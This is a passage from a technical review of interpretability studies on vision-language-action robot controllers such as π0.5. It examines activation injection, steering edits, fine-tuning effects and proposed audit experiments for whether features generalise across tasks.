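However, the override rate is a coarse measure. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the timesteps of A's recording before injecting it into π0.5, 87.0% of 54 episodes still counted as following A, compared with 100% in the original order. A robot cannot perform a task from a scrambled recording, so a high override rate alone does not show that it carried out A's movements in sequence. Comparing the gripper's whole path is a stricter test. In π0.5, the gripper's path under injection was closer to A's than to B's in 90.7% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal and 86.4% on LIBERO-Spatial.

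### The same test on a real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial arm from Universal Robots. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and the robot succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts. They tested injection on two of the tasks: putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one.

With activations from the stacking task injected while the instruction asked for the toy, the arm followed the stacking task in all 26 runs. With activations from the toy task injected while the instruction asked for stacking, it followed the toy task in 18 of 26 runs. In the other eight, the arm also reached for the toy first, but it failed to grasp it and then did something else. The arm never followed the wrong task in 49 runs without injection, and did so once in 48 runs with random directions injected.

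They then moved the object that A's recording depended on by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs with injection, 25 in each direction, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper on empty air. When two blocks had swapped places, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. With A's instruction and no injection, the same controller reached for the object in its new position.

### A motor program bound to the workspace

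In an earlier workshop version of the study, Grant and colleagues reported that no task transferred in any of the more than 528 pairs tested. They took this as evidence that VLAs contain movements grounded in a scene rather than abstract tasks. The result could equally have meant that injecting activations broke the controller. The newer path measurements largely rule out this explanation for π0.5, and the study's conclusion is now more specific.

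On this account, a fine-tuned VLA uses the scene to select a stored movement rather than to compute where to go. Grant and colleagues call these stored movements coordinate-bound motor programs. Each program leads to fixed points in the workspace, regardless of what is there now. The instruction matters only when the scene does not determine which program to run. This would explain why these controllers so often fail when an object has moved. It would also be a problem for an auditor looking for policy-level features, since the parts of the network that produce movement would contain a separate program for each task.

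Several controls support the claim. The injected activations lie far from those the expert normally produces, but random directions lie at least as far away and don't reproduce the effect. An equal mix of A's and B's activations still redirected 34 of 35 episodes. Versions of π0.5 fine-tuned on 168, 512 and 1,693 episodes each followed A in 54 of 54 runs, so the effect isn't specific to one amount of training data.

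Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the program could be bound to positions relative to the scene, such as "left of the cabinet", that happened to match the recorded ones. Moving the entire simulated world by a fixed amount would test this, but they did not try it. The program could also be bound to the arm's starting pose. In LIBERO, π0.5's actions are small displacements, so a replay from the usual pose ends at the recorded place, while one started five centimetres to the left should end five centimetres to the left of that place.

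### Why the last layer cannot settle the question

A more basic problem is that a controller with a perfectly general policy would give the same result. Suppose the basket was 20 centimetres along the table in A's scene and is 35 centimetres along in B's. A shared controller, $G = V(S)$, looks up the requested object's current position and reaches there. Copying "basket" from A's run into B's would send the arm to 35 centimetres. Even a general policy must hold definite coordinates by the time it moves the arm, so copying the looked-up position would send the arm to 20 centimetres, although this controller would always find the basket without the intervention.

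In π0.5, the overwritten layers come after any such lookup. The expert has 18 layers, numbered from 0, so layer 17 is the last. Once its output is replaced at every action position, nothing from scene B can reach the movement. The arithmetic of flow matching makes this explicit. In A's run, the expert's ten refinements of its starting noise, $\omega^A$, added up to $a^A - \omega^A$. Injection reproduces those refinements in B's run, which starts from different noise, $\omega^B$, so the outcome is

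$$a = \omega^B + (a^A - \omega^A) = a^A + (\omega^B - \omega^A).$$

Neither B's images nor B's instruction appears in the result. If the researcher also reuses A's noise, the last term becomes zero and the robot performs A's recorded action exactly. Grant and colleagues report this exact match in simulation. They also reused the noise on the real arm, because different noise had distorted its movements. Any controller would therefore have produced the same 50 visits to the recorded place under this injection. The visits show that the final layers specify a finished movement, but not how the controller computed it.

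The same controller's behaviour without injection is more informative. When it reached for the object in its new position, something before the last layer must have used that position, so the strong form of the claim is false for this robot and these displacements. Grant and colleagues accept that the failure to follow the object comes from the injected program, but they still describe the controller as storing such programs. After the injected recording ended, the arm performed fragments of its trained tasks at their trained positions, which supports their description. But by then the robot was in a situation unlike its demonstrations, so this is weak evidence about its normal operation.

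The LIBERO version of π0.5 often fails when objects move, yet injecting activations into its last layers gave practically the same result as injecting them into the controller that could follow a moved object. The injection test therefore cannot distinguish between the two.

The two accounts also make different predictions about training on more diverse data. Grant and colleagues expect the override rate to fall, because a more flexible controller should rely less on stored programs. If the rate in π0.5 only reflects where they injected the activations, it should stay near 100%.

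Late injection has a similarly strong effect in at least one other controller. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes patching the last of VLA-Adapter's 24 action blocks. When a reworded instruction had changed the predicted action, copying in the activation for the original wording removed 96.8% of the difference. Copying in an activation from the wrong task shifted the action towards that task.

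The OpenVLA-OFT results don't offer a better test. Grant and colleagues also injected activations into the model's first layer and several middle ones, but they report a single rate for all depths. When the two runs had sequences of equal length, the injection also replaced the activations at the image positions, so the later layers again had no information about scene B.

### Choosing the goal in the backbone

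A gentler intervention lets the controller still use the scene. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words of the same length, so the controller had no goal. They then edited one layer of the backbone, mostly at the positions where the instruction had been, to restore what the real instruction would have contributed. In π0.5, the edit added the same direction at each of these positions. In the other controllers, it added the average difference at each position between the activations for the real instruction and those for the filler.

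| Controller | Filler only | Real instruction | Filler plus edit | Random edit | Edit from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12/150 | 139/150 | 113/150 | 6/150 | 2/150 |
| SmolVLA | 0/50 | 46/50 | 26/50 | 0/150 | 1/150 |
| X-VLA | 2/90 | 86/90 | 50/90 | 3/90 | 0/90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3/100 | 91/100 | 93/100 | 10/100 | 0/100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6/30 | 30/30 | 8/30 | 6/30 | 0/30 |

The edit restored the chosen task in four of the five controllers. It had almost no effect in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate backbone. In π0.5, an earlier trial at layers 9 and 13 failed, but the edit worked at layers 2 and 5, so the instruction apparently reaches the later layers early on.

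This suggests another explanation for the injection results. The network might first select a general goal, then combine it with the scene to get a location, and finally turn that location into a specific movement. If so, Grant and colleagues found specific coordinates downstream because any policy has them there, and the parts that could be policy-level are upstream.

The editing experiment fits this reading but does not establish it, because the edits came from runs in the same scenes, with the objects in their usual places. An early direction that encoded "fetch the wine bottle" and one that encoded "run stored routine number four" would have worked equally well.

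### Where the division lies

On their project page, Grant and colleagues describe the expert as handling "how" and the backbone as handling "what". In SmolVLA, injecting activations into the expert sent the arm to wrong places, while injecting them into the backbone mostly left it stalled. Linear probes also recovered the physical state much better from SmolVLA's expert than from its backbone. In π0.5, probes identified the goal only modestly better in the backbone, with up to 76.4% accuracy there and 62.6% at the end of the expert.

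Another experiment in π0.5 gives limited evidence that goals and movements occupy separate parts of an activation. Grant and colleagues picked the 20 numbers, out of 1,024 in an expert activation, that best distinguished four goals, and copied only those from task A into task B. The robot still completed B in most of the five pairs, which they take as evidence of the separation. But copying 15 numbers chosen for their link to movement disrupted B just as little. Replacing 2% of an activation may have little effect whichever numbers are chosen, and they report no comparison with 20 numbers chosen at random.

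The backbone also contains information about where to act, as well as what to do. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* finds that most of the backbone's influence on the action expert passes through a band of middle-to-late layers, which already contain spatial information relevant to the task. In the apple-and-banana experiment, these connections seemed to carry the target's location. If so, the backbone would turn a general goal into a specific place before the action expert runs.

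Grant and colleagues propose suspecting the expert when a robot moves confidently to the wrong place, and the backbone when it never commits to a movement. But an expert that correctly follows a wrong location from the backbone would also send the arm confidently to the wrong place, so an engineer who relied on this rule could retrain the wrong network.

### Blending two tasks in π0

In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) tested whether goals from two tasks could be combined in the backbone of π0. For each task, Li ran π0 on 20 demonstrations, recorded the activations at the instruction's positions in every layer, and averaged them over time to get the task's text latent, $\mathcal{T}$. With a blank instruction, π0 succeeded in 16% to 28% of runs on three groups of LIBERO tasks. Adding the text latent raised this to between 81% and 94%, so the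 latent contains most of what π0 needs from an instruction.

Li then built 20 new tasks from parts of familiar ones. For example, π0 had learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put the bowl on top of a cabinet, but not to put the cheese on the cabinet. To combine two tasks, Li adds a mixture that shifts gradually from the first task to the second, and subtracts the opposite mixture. With $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 1 during the episode, the sum simplifies to

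$$h' = h + (1-2\alpha)\left(\mathcal{T}^1 - \mathcal{T}^2\right).$$

At the start, this adds the first task and removes the second. Halfway through it changes nothing, and at the end it adds the second task and removes the first.

Blending raised π0's success on the new tasks from 9% to 83%, while none of three other controllers exceeded 21% without help. Part of the gain has a simpler explanation, because switching π0's written instruction from the first task's to the second's halfway through the episode already raised success to 69%. Blending also depended on the new task's written instruction, and success fell to 25% when the instruction was blank. Even so, π0 evidently has skills that it can combine in new orders but does not combine on its own.

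Li also found that early layers mattered most. Blending in a single early layer gave more than 20% success, and the effect declined after layer 6. Similarly, Grant and colleagues could restore a goal in π0.5 at early layers.

However, the new combinations succeeded in scenes where the robot had already learned to reach the required places. To see what the text latents referred to, Li put a carton of orange juice where the wine bottle had stood in training and moved the bottle to another spot within reach. When he used the text latent for picking up the wine bottle, the arm picked up the juice. Four tasks of this kind succeeded in 85% of runs. In a separate test on LIBERO-Object, four controllers all failed every time the target stood outside the two places used in training. The arm went to the target's old place and put whatever object was there in the basket.

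Li concludes that these controllers map object names to demonstrated places. In π0, the goal that Li injected upstream already behaved like a place, which undermines the idea that upstream selection is general. The grasp was broader, since it worked on objects that π0 had never handled in that scene. π0 thus appears to combine a grasping skill that works on several objects with destinations tied to particular places, so an auditor would have to judge the scope of each separately.

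### Injecting at earlier layers

To test whether an early goal directs the robot to an object or to a stored place, the auditor can copy activations at several depths into a scene where A's object has moved. She should leave the activations at the image positions unchanged so that the network can still locate the object.

| What she copies from task A | If the controller finds the object in the scene | If it stores a place for each task |
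|---|---|---|
| Early backbone, instruction positions | Arm goes to the object's new place | Arm goes to the old place |
| What the late backbone passes to the expert | Arm goes to the old place | Arm goes to the old place |
| Last layers of the expert | Arm goes to the old place | Arm goes to the old place |

Only the first row separates the two accounts. The main injection experiment on π0.5 belongs to the last row, so it can't separate them. The depth at which the arm stops following the object would also show roughly where the network turns a goal into a location.

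The choice of layer matters even at the instruction positions. Li found that these positions take in information about the destination and the arm from the camera image, so a copy from a late layer could bring A's old location along with the goal. The auditor should therefore start with the earliest layer at which the edit works. She also needs a controller that finds the moved object when nobody intervenes, as the UR10e version of π0.5 does. Grant and colleagues could add the early-layer direction for the toy task under a filler instruction, with the toy 10 to 15 centimetres from its usual place. So far they have reported early edits with objects in their usual places, but with moved objects they have injected only into the last layers.

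In the apple-and-banana experiment, copying the noun's early activations redirected the arm to the other object. Within the experiment's limits, this result comes closest to showing that object selection is general and happens upstream.

Other attempts to inject activations earlier in the network have given weaker results. *STAGE* (2026) reports a preliminary test on 100 examples in which the target object changed. Copying the new target's activations into layer 16 of OpenVLA, halfway through the network, changed the predicted actions, but only 37% of them moved closer to the action for the new target. The average distance from that action rose slightly, from 1.29 to 1.34. *STAGE* takes this as a sign that readable information did not transfer easily to the action, but not as proof that the controller ignores it.

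*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) replaces everything the action expert reads from the backbone with what it would read for another task in the same scene. The predicted movements shifted towards the other task, but the robot never completed that task in a full episode. The experimenters computed the replacement only once, from the first image, so the expert had no updated view of the table as the arm moved. The failure may reflect this outdated input more than how the network represents goals.

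Features in late layers may still be policy-level even if those layers always contain finished coordinates. The coordinates change from task to task, but the network may encode them in the same way each time. To test this, the auditor could use some of her tasks to find a direction in the last layers that represents the target's position, then shift that represented position by ten centimetres in held-out tasks. If the arm lands ten centimetres to the side in all of them, the feature is policy-level over that range of tasks, although each movement it helps to produce is specific to one scene.

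## Checking the labels against training and generalisation

If features labelled policy-level control behaviour across tasks, a controller with more of them should cope better with new tasks. Training that narrows what a robot can do should also leave fewer of these features, or weaken their effect on the arm. Researchers would have to compare several controllers to check either prediction, but so far they have examined the features of only one at a time.

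### Unused features and absent ones

Suppose an auditor finds a feature for "the left cup". An engineer then fine-tunes the controller on demonstrations that use only the right cup, and afterwards the robot takes the right cup even when asked for the left. The feature may have disappeared, or it may still be there without affecting the arm. The auditor can distinguish these cases by checking whether asking for the left cup still activates the feature and whether strengthening the feature still moves the arm.

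| "Left cup" activates the feature | Strengthening it moves the arm left | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The feature still works, but other signals outweigh it |
| Yes | No | Later layers no longer use it |
| No | Yes | The instruction no longer reaches it |
| No | No | The feature is absent |

Fine-tuning can also change a feature's direction, so she should train a new dictionary before concluding that the feature is absent. None of the studies below runs both checks on the same feature, but several give partial evidence.

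### What fine-tuning does to the scores

Swann and colleagues compared versions of π0.5 after different amounts of fine-tuning on DROID. One version used knowledge insulation, a training method that helps preserve what the backbone learned from ordinary images and text.

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain that the backbone needs protection because a new action expert starts with random weights. In ordinary training, the expert's error signals, called gradients, flow back into the backbone and change it before the expert has learned anything useful. In one of their examples, a controller trained this way was told to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of trash instead.

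Freezing the backbone does not solve the problem. When Driess and colleagues tried it, the robot's success rate was 0%, because the backbone had never learned from robot data. Their method trains both parts at once, with the combined error

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j \log p(y_{j+1}\mid x_{1:j}) + \alpha\,\big\|\omega - a - f(a^{\tau})\big\|^2 .$$

The first term measures how well the backbone predicts the next token $y_{j+1}$ from the earlier ones. The tokens include text and a compressed form of the robot's movements. The second term measures how well the expert's output $f$ predicts the difference between the noise $\omega$ and the demonstrated movement $a$, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The gradient of the second term updates the expert but not the backbone, so the backbone learns about movement only from tokens. The method also includes ordinary image-and-text data in training. At run time,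 the expert still takes the backbone's activations as input.

Swann and colleagues applied their classifier to every feature in layer 5 of each version's backbone. The last column below shows how much episode coverage would have to change, with everything else fixed, to produce each median probability's difference from the 90,000-step version under the DROID formula.

| Version of π0.5 | Median P(general) | Equivalent difference in coverage |
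|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 0.190 | +2.5 points |
| 30,000 steps | 0.181 | 0 |
| 60,000 steps | 0.179 | −0.6 points |
| 90,000 steps | 0.181 | 0 |
| Knowledge insulation | 0.206 | +6.8 points |

These differences are small. The median fell from step 10,000 to step 30,000, then stayed level while training tripled. Swann and colleagues suggest that π0.5 begins to forget its general abilities as soon as fine-tuning starts, but they list no median for the model before fine-tuning. Each version also needs its own dictionary, and without dictionaries trained from different seeds, nobody can tell whether a gap of 0.01 exceeds the variation between two dictionaries for the same network.

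The median score is also a poor measure of how many general features a network has. It is about 0.2, and the classifier labels a feature with that score memorised in every version. If the share of general features in a layer doubled from 5% to 10%, and the remaining features kept their scores, the median would rise only to about the old 53rd percentile. The number of features scoring above one half would be more informative.

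During ordinary fine-tuning, episode coverage also fell and features stayed active for longer stretches. Knowledge insulation reversed both trends. These results agree with the medians but are not independent support, because the classifier uses both coverage and duration. Swann and colleagues call the shifts subtle and ask for a more rigorous evaluation. They did not check the label by testing whether the versions with higher medians performed better in new tasks.

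Their appendix gives another reason for caution, because it describes the released LIBERO and DROID versions of π0.5 as trained with knowledge insulation. The earlier counts came from these versions, and more than nine in ten layer 5 features were classified as memorised. If the appendix and the classifier are right, most features remain narrow even with knowledge insulation.

### Whether varied data produces general features

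A larger difference appears between controllers trained on different datasets. Across all tested layers, leaving out π0.5's action expert, the share of features labelled general rises from OpenVLA to the LIBERO version of π0.5, and again to the DROID version. Swann and colleagues call this a "clear and definitive pattern" and attribute it to larger and more diverse data. But other things changed along with the data:

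| | OpenVLA | π0.5, LIBERO | π0.5, DROID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of general features | 0.45% | 2.6% | 10.8% |
| Tasks in the recordings | 10 | 40 | 1,545 |
| Average episode, in timesteps | 122 | 162 | 284 |
| Separate action expert | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dictionary size relative to the layer | Half | Equal | Equal |
| Formula for "general" | LIBERO | LIBERO | DROID |

OpenVLA and π0.5 differ in their networks as well as their data, so we can learn almost nothing about the effect of data diversity by comparing them. Comparing the two versions of π0.5 is better, but the classifier's formula still differs between them. DROID's episodes are also longer, which gives a feature more time to fire and more chances to switch on again. This can raise its score even if the network uses it in the same way.

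A researcher could remove much of this doubt without a robot by applying both formulas to both versions of π0.5 and cutting the DROID recordings into pieces as long as LIBERO episodes. If DROID still had about four times the share of general features, the case for diversity would be much stronger.

A separate problem with the OpenVLA figure is that it appears to pair a controller fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial with recordings from LIBERO-Goal. One of the two names may be a mistake, since the appendix also assigns an example episode with the instruction "put the bowl on the plate" to LIBERO-Object.

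If the mismatch is real, the 99.55% share of features classed as memorised may not measure memorisation. The statistics are meant for recordings from the fine-tuning data, where a feature that fires in only a few similar episodes may have memorised them. LIBERO-Goal recordings could not show which LIBERO-Spatial episodes a feature had memorised, and a feature might fire narrowly only because the tasks were unfamiliar to the network. Until someone repeats the measurement with matching data, the OpenVLA figure should not serve as the low end of a scale of diversity.

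### Abilities that survive narrow training

Behavioural experiments give clearer evidence that a controller can keep an ability without using it. In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on 80 real or 100 simulated demonstrations of one task, all with the same instruction. They then tested it in the same kind of scene, changing only the object or location named in the instruction. They call it "lock-in" when a robot keeps carrying out the instruction it was trained on.

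They tried two remedies. During training, they added a penalty, $\lambda\|\theta_v-\theta_v^{\text{pre}}\|^2$, that kept the weights of the image encoder, $\theta_v$, close to their original values. At run time, they calculated the expert's refinement of the movement twice, once under the new instruction ($v^+$) and once under the trained one ($v^-$), and exaggerated the difference:

$$v = v^- + w\,(v^+ - v^-).$$

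With $w=1$, the robot gets the new instruction. Suppose −1 means moving to the right cup and +1 means moving to the left one. If the trained instruction gives −1 and the new one gives −0.8, the robot still goes right. With $w=10$, the difference of 0.2 is multiplied by 10, so the result is −1 + 10 × 0.2 = +1 and the robot goes left. If both instructions give exactly −1, changing $w$ has no effect.

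This guidance does not change any weights, so it can reveal an ability the controller already has. The table shows the number of successes in 20 attempts under the new instructions.

| Changed instruction | Restrained encoder, no guidance | Restrained encoder, guidance | Unrestrained encoder, guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue mug, not green | 17 | 19 | 9 |
| Green block on blue, not blue on green | 18 | 19 | 7 |
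| Apple or carrot, not bread | 15 | 17 | 2 |
| Upper microwave, not lower | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Right plate, not left | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Left cup, not right | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Door with an apple label, not a banana | 0 | 13 | 0 |

All three versions succeeded in at least 16 of 20 attempts under the trained instructions, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference between them. In the last four tasks, adding guidance raised the controller with a restrained encoder from no successes to between 11 and 14. This controller must have kept some response to the new instruction, but one too weak to redirect the arm without guidance. This is good evidence of an unused ability.

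With an unrestrained encoder, the same guidance achieved nothing in those four tasks. This suggests that the relevant information was lost, but the remaining difference may instead have been too small or too distorted to amplify.

Each of these four tasks also offered only two targets, so a push away from the trained target could look like following the new instruction. Huang and colleagues partly addressed this by asking for the "write plate" instead of the "right plate". The robot went back to the left plate, so guidance needs a meaningful instruction. Adding a third plate would be a stronger test, because to choose correctly between two plates the robot had never used, the controller would have to represent which plate to go to as well as which to avoid.

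The comparison with the DROID version of π0.5 also bears on data diversity. That controller chose the requested apple or carrot in 18 of 20 attempts, but took the correct cup in only 11 of 20 attempts when asked for the left one and 8 of 20 when asked for the right. Varied data seems to have helped it follow object names more than the words "left" and "right". The controller never opened the labelled door under either instruction, so that task gives no evidence of which instruction it understood.

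Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, recovered unused abilities by steering activations directly. They took the LIBERO version of π0.5, left its weights alone and tested it on LIBERO-PRO tasks with new backgrounds or rearranged objects. For each task they recorded up to ten successful and ten failed attempts, then trained linear classifiers on the action expert's activations to tell success from failure. A classifier's weights, $\mathbf v$, gave the direction for steering:

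$$\mathbf r' = \mathbf r + s\,\alpha\,\frac{\|\mathbf r\|}{\|\mathbf v\|}\,\mathbf v .$$

Here $\mathbf r$ is the original activation, $\alpha$ is the size of the change relative to it, and the sign $s$ is +1 or −1. Average success over 15 tasks rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. The same approach raised the success of Cosmos Policy, a world-action model, from 35.4% to 55.4%.

The gain shows that π0.5 could do these tasks more reliably than it normally did. But Lei and colleagues chose tasks where it already succeeded roughly 10% to 85% of the time, because they needed examples of both success and failure. They left out the kinds of change that made it fail almost completely, where it would be most likely to lack the ability. Their result therefore can't show how often failures come from abilities the model has but doesn't use.

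The result also doesn't show that the recovered ability depends on policy-level features. Each task had its own directions, and the experimenters chose the strength and sign for each one by trial and error. They counted an attempt as failing from the moment the gripper left the space covered by successful attempts, so a classifier might have learned little more than where the arm was. A broader test would be to fit a direction on some tasks and use it in others with the same sign and strength. If it still helped, it would be a candidate for a policy-level feature.

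### Training only the heads that suit a task

Another way to look for existing structure is to adapt a small part of the network and see how much the robot improves. Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this with attention heads in *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*. They gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations of a task on a real arm. For each head, they found the moments in different demonstrations when its activations were most alike and checked whether the robot's actions were alike too. Then they trained 20 of the backbone's 144 heads, along with the MLPs in the same layers.

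This training raised the success rate for placing a marker in a mug from 10% to 72.5%, compared with 62.5% for a standard method that adapted all the heads. In four of five tasks, π0.5 had a higher success rate with the selected heads than with the standard method. In the fifth, pressing a button, it succeeded 85% of the time with the selected heads and 90% with the standard method. With 40 attempts per task, some of these differences could be due to chance.

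The heads grouped similar moments before they had learned the new task, so the network already contained relevant structure. But an ablation suggests that this structure was not enough. Success on the marker task was 10% when Mitra and colleagues trained only the part of each selected head that controls where it attends, and 80% when they also trained the MLPs. The MLPs can form new features, so this experiment can't distinguish an existing but unused feature from one that training created.

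The selected heads differed between the marker task and a task with a cube, which Mitra and colleagues interpret as specialisation. But the method ranks heads by how well they predict one task's actions, so a head that helps in every task could be left off one task's list because 20 others scored slightly higher there. To show that a head is task-level, they would have to block it in both tasks and find an effect in only one.

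The tests of generalisation gave mixed results. After training on the marker task alone, the robot could pick up a mug, which it had not been trained to do, in 65% of attempts with selected heads and 42.5% with the standard method. When the training also included the cube task, those rates fell to at most 20% with selected heads and zero with the standard method. Two tasks are still very narrow data, but the result is a warning that adding a task need not make a controller more general. Selected heads also gave higher success when the experimenters changed the marker's shape or added distracting objects. Most of that advantage came from a higher starting score, since the two changes lowered success by similar amounts, 35 and 32.5 percentage points with selected heads and 40 and 32.5 with the standard method.

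### Predicting success from the image

The most direct attempt to connect a controller's workings with its success on new tasks scores parts of the image instead of features. *Embodied Interpretability* blurs random patches of the image and scores each part by how much π0.5's planned action tends to change when that part is blurred. The experimenters then calculate what share of the highest-scoring area shows things irrelevant to the task, such as a wall or a shadow. This share should be low for a controller that relies on the task's objects.

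They fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 others. It succeeded in 59% of attempts at the familiar tasks and 24% at the new ones. Across all 41 tasks, each run with five random seeds, the irrelevant share correlated with success at −0.77, so the robot failed more often at tasks where it relied more on the background.

This is a strong correlation, but it combines familiar and new tasks. Suppose every familiar task had an irrelevant share of 0.2 and a success rate of 59%, while every new one had a share of 0.4 and a success rate of 24%. The correlation would be −1, even though the score would not distinguish between new tasks. Correlations within the 23 new tasks would be more convincing. Task difficulty could also affect both numbers, since small objects are hard to grasp and leave more of the image as background.

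Even a correlation within the new tasks would apply to only one controller. It could help an auditor predict which tasks that robot will struggle with, but not which of two robots generalises better. The score also can't distinguish unused features from absent ones, because a network that relies on the wall may have no feature for the cup, or may have one that it doesn't use.

### An experiment that would test the label

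Some of these studies vary training but don't measure how broadly features control behaviour, while others measure features but don't test how the same controllers generalise. Black and colleagues varied the number of places that supplied π0.5's household data and compared how the resulting versions behaved, but they did not compare the versions' features.

A better experiment would start every controller from the same copy of π0.5 and keep the skills, number of demonstrations and number of training steps the same, but spread the demonstrations over 1, 4, 16 or 64 scenes. Training each version with and without knowledge insulation, from three random seeds, would produce 24 controllers. With 24 independent controllers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 0.88 for the five in the fine-tuning comparison.

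She would test every controller's features on the same new tasks and scenes. Each controller needs its own dictionaries, but their size and number of active features should stay the same, and she should train them with several seeds. She would change features at one fixed relative strength, compare the effects with those of random directions, and count the features whose effects are both broad and consistent, rather than classify features by when they fire. She has to set the threshold for counting a feature before she sees any results. She would then use a separate set of new tasks to measure behaviour, including where the arm goes when the controller fails.

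More varied training data might both increase the number of policy-level features and improve behaviour, without the features causing the improvement. To test whether the features matter, a researcher could remove them as a group from the controllers that generalise best. If they matter, success on new tasks should fall much further than it does when she removes an equally large group of active task-level features. If it doesn't, the features labelled policy-level are not what makes those controllers general.

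Finally, she could fine-tune each controller on 80 demonstrations with a single instruction and repeat the two checks for unused and absent features. Any audit that has to remain valid after an update should include a small version of this test. The feature for keeping clear of hands may still fire after the update, and a monitor that reads it would work as before, even though the arm no longer moves away.
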